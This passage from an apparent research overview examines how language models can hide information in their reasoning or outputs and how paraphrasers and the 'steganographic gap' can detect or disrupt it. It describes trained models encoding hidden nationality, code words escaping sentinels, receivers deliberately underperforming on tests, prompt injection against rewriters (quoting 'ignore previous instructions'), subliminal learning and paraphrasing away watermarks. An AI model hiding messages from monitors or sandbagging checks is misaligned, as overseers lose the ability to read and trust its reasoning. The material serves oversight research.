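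If the two copies are equally accurate, the original reasoning may have contained no code. The code may also have survived paraphrasing and been learned by both copies, or it may have been too hard for either to learn. Unequal accuracy is just as ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have removed honest steps or used a style that is harder to imitate.

In the discussion below his post, Roger estimated how much a partly effective paraphraser could have missed. He would have been very surprised if it had broken less than a fifth of the links between wording and later reasoning. If it broke at least a fifth, hidden reasoning could account for at most about five times the observed difference in accuracy, or roughly 7 percentage points, while reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points. A difference of 5 points in a future model would worry him much more, because hidden reasoning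 could then account for up to 25 points, as much as half of the benefit. He called this a rough sketch, partly because a small amount of readable reasoning might provide most of the benefit.

The test can't show whether a rewriter works, because its result means little unless the rewriter works. Anwar and colleagues therefore tested paraphrasers on codes they had planted.

### Two paraphrasers and six hidden channels

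In their experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then, in a separate step, accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summary did not mention. Financial facts alone predicted the correct decision only about 70 percent of the time. The researchers trained the model to hide the nationality in the summary in one of six ways, two each in the formatting, the language and the meaning. They also trained it to decide from these summaries, and its decisions were always correct before any rewriting.

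They then tried two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. The mild instructions, adapted from Roger's, were to keep every detail. The aggressive instructions were to disrupt every possible hidden channel while preserving the meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions after paraphrasing; guessing would give about 50 percent.

| Where the nationality was hidden | After mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
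|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first method | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second method | 96% | 74% |
| Choice of words | 84% | 38% |
| Sentence structure | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first method | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second method | 100% | 100% |

Mild rewriting fully disrupted only one channel. Aggressive rewriting disrupted all four channels that hid content in formatting and language, but barely affected the two that hid it in the meaning. Those two, like the spies' cigar orders, survive any rewrite that keeps the meaning.

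Aggressive rewriting also damaged the honest content. A model compared the originals with the paraphrases and flagged 16 percent of the aggressive paraphrases as having lost or changed something important, against 3 percent of the mild ones. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses, a twelvefold error. "12 years" became "a decade and a half", and some exact figures became vague or disappeared.

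Aggressive rewriting biased decisions in favour of applicants. The researchers had a separate model make decisions from 2,000 summaries with nothing hidden in them. After rewriting, the model accepted 74 percent of the applicants it should have accepted, up from 71 percent, but rejected only 59 percent of those it should have rejected, down from 67 percent. The rewritten summaries were vaguer and left out some of the high expenses and other bad signs that would have led to a rejection. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, so an overseer who checked only that figure could have missed the bias.

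Anwar and colleagues caution that codes which develop on their own during training may be noisier and easier to disrupt than planted ones. Their results show that paraphrasing can fail but don't establish how often it would.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose comparing how much a message helps two readers. The receiver can decode anything hidden in it. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If the message helps the receiver more, it probably contains something only the receiver can use.

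This depends on the idea of usable information, which is how much a message improves a given kind of reader's performance on a given task. A letter in French has no usable information for somebody who reads only English, however much it says. Let *U*(*X*) be the best average score that such readers can achieve from the question *X* alone, and *U*(*X*, *Z*) their best score when they also see the message *Z*. The usable information is then

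*I* = *U*(*X*, *Z*) − *U*(*X*)

To calculate the steganographic gap, the overseer:

1. Chooses a task with known answers and a way of scoring it, such as accuracy.
2. Has the receiver do the task without the message and then with it. The improvement is *I*_rec.
3. Does the same with the sentinel to find *I*_sen.
4. Subtracts the sentinel's improvement from the receiver's, which gives *I*_rec − *I*_sen.

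Dividing the gap by *I*_rec gives the normalized gap, 1 − *I*_sen/*I*_rec, which is the share of the message's value to the receiver that the sentinel misses. It is 0 if both benefit equally, 1 if the sentinel gets nothing, and negative if the sentinel benefits more.

In one experiment, models had to track whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips, and some learned to use code words in their reasoning. One such model's reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points and raised the accuracy of a sentinel that knew some of the code words by 37. Dividing the 15-point gap by 52 gives a normalized gap of about 0.29, which means the sentinel missed 29 percent of the reasoning's value. A sentinel that knew none of the code words missed 92 percent.

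The number of unfamiliar words didn't determine the result. Two code words were new to the sentinel in each of two pairings, but the normalized gap was 0.29 in one and 0.70 in the other. The overseer has to measure what the sentinel understands, because he can't work it out from the code.

#### Value instead of volume

Residual capacity measures how many hidden bits get through, while the gap measures how much those bits help the receiver. The gap can be large even if only one bit gets through, as long as that bit settles a decision, while a long message unrelated to the task produces no gap. The gap is therefore a suitable measure for short secrets, such as a missile silo's number, provided the overseer thinks to test for silo numbers.

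The choice of task can change the result. In one test, the researchers scrambled the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the problem, because the sentinel could still follow the numbers. But when the sentinel had to find remarks about being in a test that the researchers had inserted, the gap rose sharply as the scrambling increased.

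The gap can also reveal a message that no statistical test could find. Suppose half of the messages hide something, the task is to tell whether a given message does, and the receiver is always right. A sentinel that can run any statistical test will be right with probability (1 + *T*)/2, where *T* measures how much the two kinds of message differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The normalized gap is then 1 − *T*. If the sentinel is right 60 percent of the time, *T* is 0.2 and the normalized gap is 0.8. If the messages are perfectly hidden, *T* is 0 and the normalized gap reaches its maximum of 1.

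#### Checking a rewriter

An overseer can check a rewriter by measuring the gap before and after the rewrite. Without rewriting, each of the six channels in the loan summaries gave the receiver an advantage of 27 to 52 percentage points. After aggressive rewriting, the advantage fell to 13 and 8 points for the two formatting channels and became negative for the two channels in the language. It hardly changed for the two channels in the meaning, going from 48 to 42 points in one and from 28 to 30 in the other.

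Damage to the honest content should affect both readers, so comparing them distinguishes that damage from the removal of a code better than the receiver's accuracy alone does. But the definition requires the best score any receiver could achieve, and this receiver had learned only from summaries that had not been rewritten. One that also trained on rewritten summaries might recover more. So although a large gap after rewriting shows that the receiver still has an advantage, a small gap is weaker evidence that the advantage is gone.

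A large gap can also be misleading if something other than a code causes the sentinel's errors. With one formatting channel, unfamiliar style contributed to the sentinel's errors, and it was right only 48 percent of the time. When the researchers had it restate each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65 percent, which removed about a third of the gap.

### Exposing hidden content instead of destroying it

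A rewriter can close the gap by making the message less useful to the receiver, as most wardens have done, for example by zeroing a packet's padding. It can also make the message more useful to the sentinel, which Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to do.

They trained a small model to paraphrase the coded reasoning from the coin task. They rewarded it for paraphrases with a small gap and penalized it for paraphrases that changed the receiver's answer, so it couldn't earn a high reward just by ruining the reasoning. For comparison, they trained a second paraphraser to preserve the answer without rewarding it for a small gap.

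Only the paraphraser trained to reduce the gap made the reasoning much more useful to the sentinel. It nearly eliminated the gap, and the receiver could still use the reasoning. In a related test without rewriting, giving the sentinel more time to think also reduced the gap, because the sentinel worked out the code words more often.

The size of the gap doesn't show whether a rewriter lowered the receiver's improvement or raised the sentinel's. Suppose a message improves the receiver's accuracy by 0.52 and the sentinel's by 0.04. The gap disappears if rewriting lowers the receiver's improvement to 0.04 or raises the sentinel's to 0.52, so the overseer has to look at both improvements separately.

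Exposing hidden content makes sense when the content is part of honest work. If a model has solved a problem in private shorthand, exposing the meaning lets the overseer follow the work while the model carries on. Exposure is more dangerous when the content is a secret on its way to an accomplice. Exposing the meaning of the German spies' cigar orders would have produced a plain report on British cruisers, which the censor would then have had to read and stop. An overseer who exposes secrets in outgoing messages therefore also has to act as a passive warden and hold each message until somebody has checked it.

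Exposing the code may also have been easier in this experiment than it would be elsewhere, because the paraphraser trained on a single simple code and the researchers had a model that could decode it. They did not show that the paraphraser could expose a code it had not trained on.

### Information that any reader can use

A model's wording can carry information that isn't hidden in this sense. In another version of the loan task, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model for describing applicants of one nationality in a positive tone and those of another in a negative tone, and penalized it for naming the nationality. The model then decided on each loan using its own summary. It was right about 90 percent of the time. The applicants' finances alone would have supported only 70 percent accuracy, so the tone must have carried information about the correct decision.

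The original, untrained model was the sentinel. With the summaries, both models predicted the loan decision with about 88 percent accuracy. The sentinel had started from a lower score, so the summaries helped it more than they helped the receiver, and the normalized gap was −1. The summaries helped neither model name the applicant's nationality, and the gap for that task was zero.

The gap wasn't positive because any capable reader could interpret the tone. By this definition the summaries weren't steganographic, even though they passed on a decision based on nationality. An overseer who measured only the gap would have missed the discrimination, but could have found it by comparing decisions across nationalities.

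A readable signal like this may not stay readable. Anwar and colleagues based their experiment on one by Farquhar and colleagues. They report that the model in that earlier experiment also began with a signal in the tone, but after much more training switched to a private code that gave it an advantage over an untrained reader. An overseer who tested only the early version would have found no such advantage, so the test may need to be repeated as training continues, even after a clean result.

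### Conditions and blind spots

The method requires an overseer who can intercept a message, replay it to both readers, and test their responses without letting them take actions the overseer can't undo. These conditions are easiest to meet for a model's reasoning, because the same model writes and reads it. The overseer normally can't test a receiver who is an outside accomplice with a secret key.

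The test also detects hidden content only if it promptly affects the receiver's answers. If the receiver stores an instruction and acts on it a month later, a test that lasts an hour won't detect it. The test will also miss content that is useful only when combined with a fact missing from the test. Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite list of tasks, somebody could hide a message that produces no gap on those tasks but does on a task outside the list. They recommend testing a range of tasks based on specific threats, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

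A receiver that recognizes the test could deliberately do badly. If the coin-tracking model had pretended that its reasoning improved its accuracy by only 0.37, the same gain as the sentinel's, the gap would have been zero. To match the sentinel's gain, the receiver has to know roughly how much the sentinel understands. The overseer can make that harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels. A receiver that ignored its own reasoning would also look suspicious.

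The sentinel has to be about as capable as the receiver, or the overseer may mistake a difference in ability for a code. But Roger and Greenblatt prefer a weaker model as the rewriter, so an overseer may need one model to rewrite messages and a stronger one to check the result. For the most advanced models, there may be no trusted model of equal ability to do the checking.

A sentinel's similarity to the receiver may matter as well as its ability. When Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to reason in code, sentinels based on ordinary GPT-4.1 understood more of it than sentinels based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's reasoning, though stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference. If shared tendencies are the reason, a model from the same family as the suspected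 model would make a better sentinel than an unrelated one, but the overseer might have less reason to trust it.

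## How model text differs from network packets

### No specification for prose

Handley and colleagues could go through a packet header one field at a time because published specifications defined every field. A rewriter of model text has comparable specifications for only part of the text, and how much depends on the kind of output.

Individual characters are the part of model text most like network packets. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in most of the world's scripts, often has two ways to store the same letter. Ç, for example, can be one character or a C followed by a separate cedilla, and readers see no difference. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines a procedure that converts such equivalents to one canonical form. The Consortium's *Normalization*, a page of questions and answers, confirms that running the procedure again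 changes nothing, which is the property Handley and colleagues tested in norm. When a letter has several accents, the procedure also puts them in a set order. Linguists might object to that order, but it is the same for all equivalent strings, which is enough for a warden.

Joining two normalized strings can produce one that isn't normalized, because accents at the join may need reordering. A warden that cleans a model's output piece by piece therefore has to recheck the joins. Unicode also defines looser forms of normalization that merge characters with different appearances, which can change the meaning. For example, they turn a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, so 2⁵, which equals 32, becomes 25. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying these forms blindly to arbitrary text.

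None of these forms affects a sender's choice of English words. They leave text in unaccented English letters exactly as it was, so "dead" and "deceased" both pass through unchanged. Structured data and program code fall between single characters and free prose:

| Kind of output | What fixed rules can standardize | What the sender can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Equivalent ways of storing the same letter | The text itself |
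| Structured data | Spacing and the order of fields | The values |
| Program code | Layout | Names, the order of independent steps, the method |
| Free prose | Listed synonyms, contractions, punctuation | Almost everything else |

Computers interpret code by strict rules, but no formatter can reduce all the programs that do the same job to a single canonical version. That would require deciding whether any two programs behave identically, which no procedure can do for every pair.

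Prose has no protocol specification, so researchers instead give the rewriter a list of what to preserve. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tells its paraphraser to preserve, among other things, every factual claim, name, number, example, qualification and expression of uncertainty. The aggressive instructions in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* add nuance, tone and intent to what the rewriter must keep, but also tell it to replace every stylistic feature that could hide a message. Tone depends partly on style, so the rewriter has to decide which stylistic features to keep and which to replace. It also has to judge whether the order of clauses matters, because it may reorder them only "when order doesn't carry meaning".

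### How much meaning a rewrite loses

Models often change a text's meaning even when instructed not to. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to three commercial models, then compared the models' revisions with the students'.

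The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made much larger ones that moved the essays the same way, whichever model did the editing. This happened even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A model asked to correct the grammar dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed.

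These results probably overstate the problem for a trusted rewriter. The changes of substance were invited by expert comments, which a warden's rewriter would not receive. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured the shift partly with a program that places similar texts near each other, which can respond to style as well as content. Still, a warden wants different senders' wording to become more alike because that leaves less room for signals, and here the conclusions became more alike too.

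An overseer could have another model check each rewrite against the original. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how reliable that check is by planting one change of meaning in each of 80 passages written by language models. In one passage, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent would fit the first claim but contradict the second.

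Four models then judged whether two versions of the altered passage kept the original meaning. In one, the planted change was the only difference from the original. In the other, a model had also reworded the rest of the passage but copied the altered sentence exactly. The judges should have rejected both. In a third test, they judged the reworded version again with a short checklist of changes to look for, such as changes in certainty, frequency or scope. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the passage.

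| Judge | Planted change only | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Every judge was worse at spotting errors when the rest of the passage had changed too. This is a problem for unconditional rewriting, because a thorough rewrite destroys more hidden content but also makes errors harder to spot. Judges also approved some rewrites after detecting an error in them. DeepSeek detected that one rewrite had changed "often" to "always", but described the change as minor and approved it.

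The rewriter also made other changes, although its instructions were to keep every fact and qualification. A review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20. "Possible" is a broad category, and the experiment used only one rewriter, so this isn't an error rate for rewriters in general. But Kaliutau chose difficult cases for the planted changes, not for these additional ones.

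The checklist is the most encouraging result, because it adds almost no overhead and nearly eliminated false approvals for three of the four judges. But it may also make judges reject good rewrites. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed. Kaliutau didn't test the checklist on faithful, complete paraphrases, which a trusted rewriter should produce.

Another approach is to specify the edits instead of the meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) breaks paraphrasing into explicit types of change, each tied to a particular stretch of text. A checker could then examine the edits one by one, as norm's designers examined their rules. But in that work, models still had difficulty recognizing and making these changes.

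### What a faithful rewrite has to pass on

Even a perfect rewriter would leave some hidden channels open. If it preserves everything an honest reader needs, it also preserves any signal in the sender's choice of what to tell that reader. It therefore lets through at least the hidden information that the sender can convey by choosing among acceptable answers that differ in meaning. Hopper and colleagues calculated the same kind of limit for a warden who replaces messages with acceptable substitutes.

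Packets have meaningful fields too, such as the destination address, but normalizers could ignore most of this problem because they worked mainly on headers and left the packets' content to the applications. A model's answer is nearly all content, so a text rewriter works on the part that network wardens mostly didn't change.

Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that hidden content survived ordinary paraphrasing better when it didn't depend on particular words. A paraphraser told what to look for closed much of the channel, but an overseer would first have to find this out. The defence therefore depends on detection again, at least for channels of this kind.

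An overseer who can't detect the channel could give the sender fewer meanings to choose from. American censors did this when they barred customers from specifying the flowers in an order. A system could require a yes or no, a score from 1 to 5, or a choice from a short list. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, apart from its timing, and needs no paraphrasing. Such limits work for some tasks, such as the loan decisions in the experiment by Anwar and colleagues, if nobody needs the summary, but not for explanations, essays or programs, which are useful partly because the model can choose what to include.

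### A rewriter that reads what it cleans

A normalizer that sets a reserved bit to zero does so whatever the rest of the packet contains. Attackers may be able to crash or overload the device, but they can't use the packet's contents to change that rule. A language model receives its instructions and the text to be rewritten as one sequence of words, so the text may change how the model follows its instructions.

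The rewriter may therefore follow an instruction in the text, a problem that security researchers call prompt injection. Metere accepted this risk. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which an entry on a web form could act as a command. Programmers solved it by sending commands and entries separately, so that a database can never execute an entry. David C doubts that language models will ever have as complete a solution, because they only predict what comes next and make no internal distinction between instructions and data.

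Developers can reduce the risk by labeling the text as data or training the model to give its own instructions priority. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" helps less, since an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. David C therefore recommends assuming that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and using non-AI safeguards to limit what the model can do. For example, a model that reads a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

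A trusted rewriter can easily follow this advice, because it doesn't need passwords, tools or access to other systems. But limiting its access doesn't protect the rewriting itself. A sender's message survives if the rewriter leaves certain words unchanged, which it can do without any privileges.

A fixed program can catch the simplest version of this attack. Kaliutau found that rewrites reused a median of 19 percent of the original wording, not counting the sentence they had to copy. A warden could reject any rewrite that reused much more, which would stop a rewriter that had obeyed an instruction to copy the whole text, but not one that had kept just a few important words. The sender also takes a risk, because anybody who checks the original message may notice the instruction. David C points out that attackers usually need several attempts, so keeping records of failures may expose them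 early.

Rewriters also make mistakes when nobody is trying to influence them. Kaliutau asked for rewrites within 15 percent of the original length, and 16 of the 80 fell outside that range. StegoGuard-LM's rewriter dropped part of a response's advice on time management. norm's designers made mistakes too, but they could trace each one to a rule, correct it, and rerun their saved tests. If a rewriter makes an error in one passage out of a hundred, its developers can retrain it or change its instructions, but they can't point to the rule that failed. More testing gives them a better estimate of the error rate, but it can't guarantee that the next message will be rewritten correctly.

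Fixed rules are more reliable only for differences that somebody has listed, though. A normalizer avoids misreading sentences because it applies its rules without interpreting meaning. Rewriting prose takes some judgment, so an overseer has to accept some misreadings or limit what the sender can write.

### Models with a common origin

Two accomplices on a network have to agree on a code, and one of them usually has to take over a machine. Two copies of a language model have the same training and much the same habits, so they might settle on the same code without discussing it. In that case, the overseer wouldn't get the opportunity Li and Craver identified to disrupt the correspondents before they exchanged a key.

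But the overseer often has a copy of the model too. He can give it the rewritten text and test what information it can extract, which he couldn't do with Simmons's prisoners. Researchers measured the steganographic gap this way. To evade detection, the copies would need a way to behave differently during tests, or a secret that the overseer's copy lacked.

#### Subliminal learning

The experiment in which paraphrases passed on a love of animals built on work by Cloud and colleagues, who reported subliminal learning in 2025. Their basic experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and Gisler and colleagues describe it, worked as follows:

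1. The researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal.
2. They had it continue random-looking sequences of numbers.
3. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They trained a second copy, the student, on the remaining sequences.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

Gisler and colleagues report that students of a teacher model that favoured owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful behaviour also passed from teachers to students, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

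*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the effect was much stronger when the teacher and student had the same starting point. This had seemed to be a requirement, but it wasn't strictly necessary. The study used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical increase among those students.

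| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting values and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting values and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

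In another set of tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. A warden passes on only finished text, so the experiments with numbers are the closer comparison.

Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues called it an artifact of LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. They found no effect when they trained the whole model. The effect also often disappeared when the student's opening instructions differed between training and testing. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with matching instructions and in 13 percent with no instructions.

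Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, rejected the claim that LoRA was the cause. Nief and colleagues had found the strongest effect with additions of intermediate size, and a weak effect or none with the smallest and largest. Feng and colleagues adjusted each size's learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and found the strongest effect with the smallest additions. In one test, a student with the smallest possible addition chose cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose whole model they had trained. But training the whole model also worked with far more data, and Tang and colleagues produced the effect that way too. The effect therefore isn't only an artifact of LoRA, though it depends heavily on how the student learns.

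#### What it means for a warden

These experiments show that text can pass a strict content check and still carry something that affects a related model. They don't show two models exchanging a message, because the teacher doesn't choose what to send and the student changes only through training.

A faithful rewrite may not remove the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that used each number about as often as the teacher did. These still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. So the signal can lie partly in how often the teacher uses each number, and a rewriter that has to preserve a list of numbers will preserve those frequencies too. Ordinary prose may have a similar problem. Feng and colleagues discuss other experiments in which preferences passed between unrelated models through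 normal answers. Researchers later found subtle traces of the preference in the content of those answers, and a faithful rewriter would probably have kept them.

The rewriter's origin also matters. Gisler and colleagues showed that a biased paraphraser can pass its preference to a student built on the same model. Preference rose by 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles, but by less than 4 for the other three animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the finding with a preference for tigers in a different model, Llama 3.1. Gisler and colleagues used other models, but no people, to check that the paraphrases were faithful. Small differences in meaning could therefore have contributed to the effect, and Kaliutau's results make that possibility harder to dismiss.

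Developers who plan to train a model on rewritten text can reduce this risk by choosing a rewriter from an unrelated model family. Results from Tang and colleagues suggest this would weaken the effect but not always eliminate it.

Developers can also change how the student learns, but the evidence on this conflicts. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* penalized students for moving away from their original behaviour early in training. With number sequences, this cut the average rise in preference from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points. But Feng and colleagues found that other penalties on how much a model changes made the transfer stronger, so the kind of penalty seems to matter. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. These defences all require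 control over the student's training, which the people who run a rewriter may not have.

### Watermarks

Rewriting can also remove signals that the overseer wants to keep, such as watermarks. A common watermarking method makes the model slightly favour certain words, depending on the few words before them. A detector then checks whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance. Changing one word can therefore disturb the pattern for the words after it.

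*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between text quality and resistance to paraphrasing. When the watermark pattern depends on a longer run of preceding words, the text reads better but a paraphrase breaks the watermark more easily. Translating the text into another language and back can also weaken the watermark.

In recent tests, paraphrasing seriously weakened watermarks but did not always erase them. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) had one model paraphrase watermarked text from two others. The detector still found the watermark in 34.9 percent of the paraphrased texts from one model and 57.0 percent from the other, and it wrongly flagged at most 1.1 percent of paraphrased texts that had no watermark. The paraphrases stayed fairly close to the originals in meaning, scoring 0.63 on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score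 0. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

Other watermarks survive paraphrasing better. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) creates a signature by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes. The signature survived a strong paraphrasing program better than a common word-based watermark did, particularly in free-form writing. *AliMark* (2026) works with whole sentences instead of individual words to resist paraphrasing. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tests detection on text that models have paraphrased up to eight times in a row.

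An overseer who controls the last step can more easily resolve the conflict between rewriting and watermarking. The rewriter can add its own watermark, just as a network warden can clean a packet before IPsec protects it. The new mark would identify the rewriter, so the operator would also have to record which model wrote the original. If the operator keeps the original text, investigators can compare a suspicious copy with it, even after an outsider has paraphrased the rewritten text again and removed the mark.
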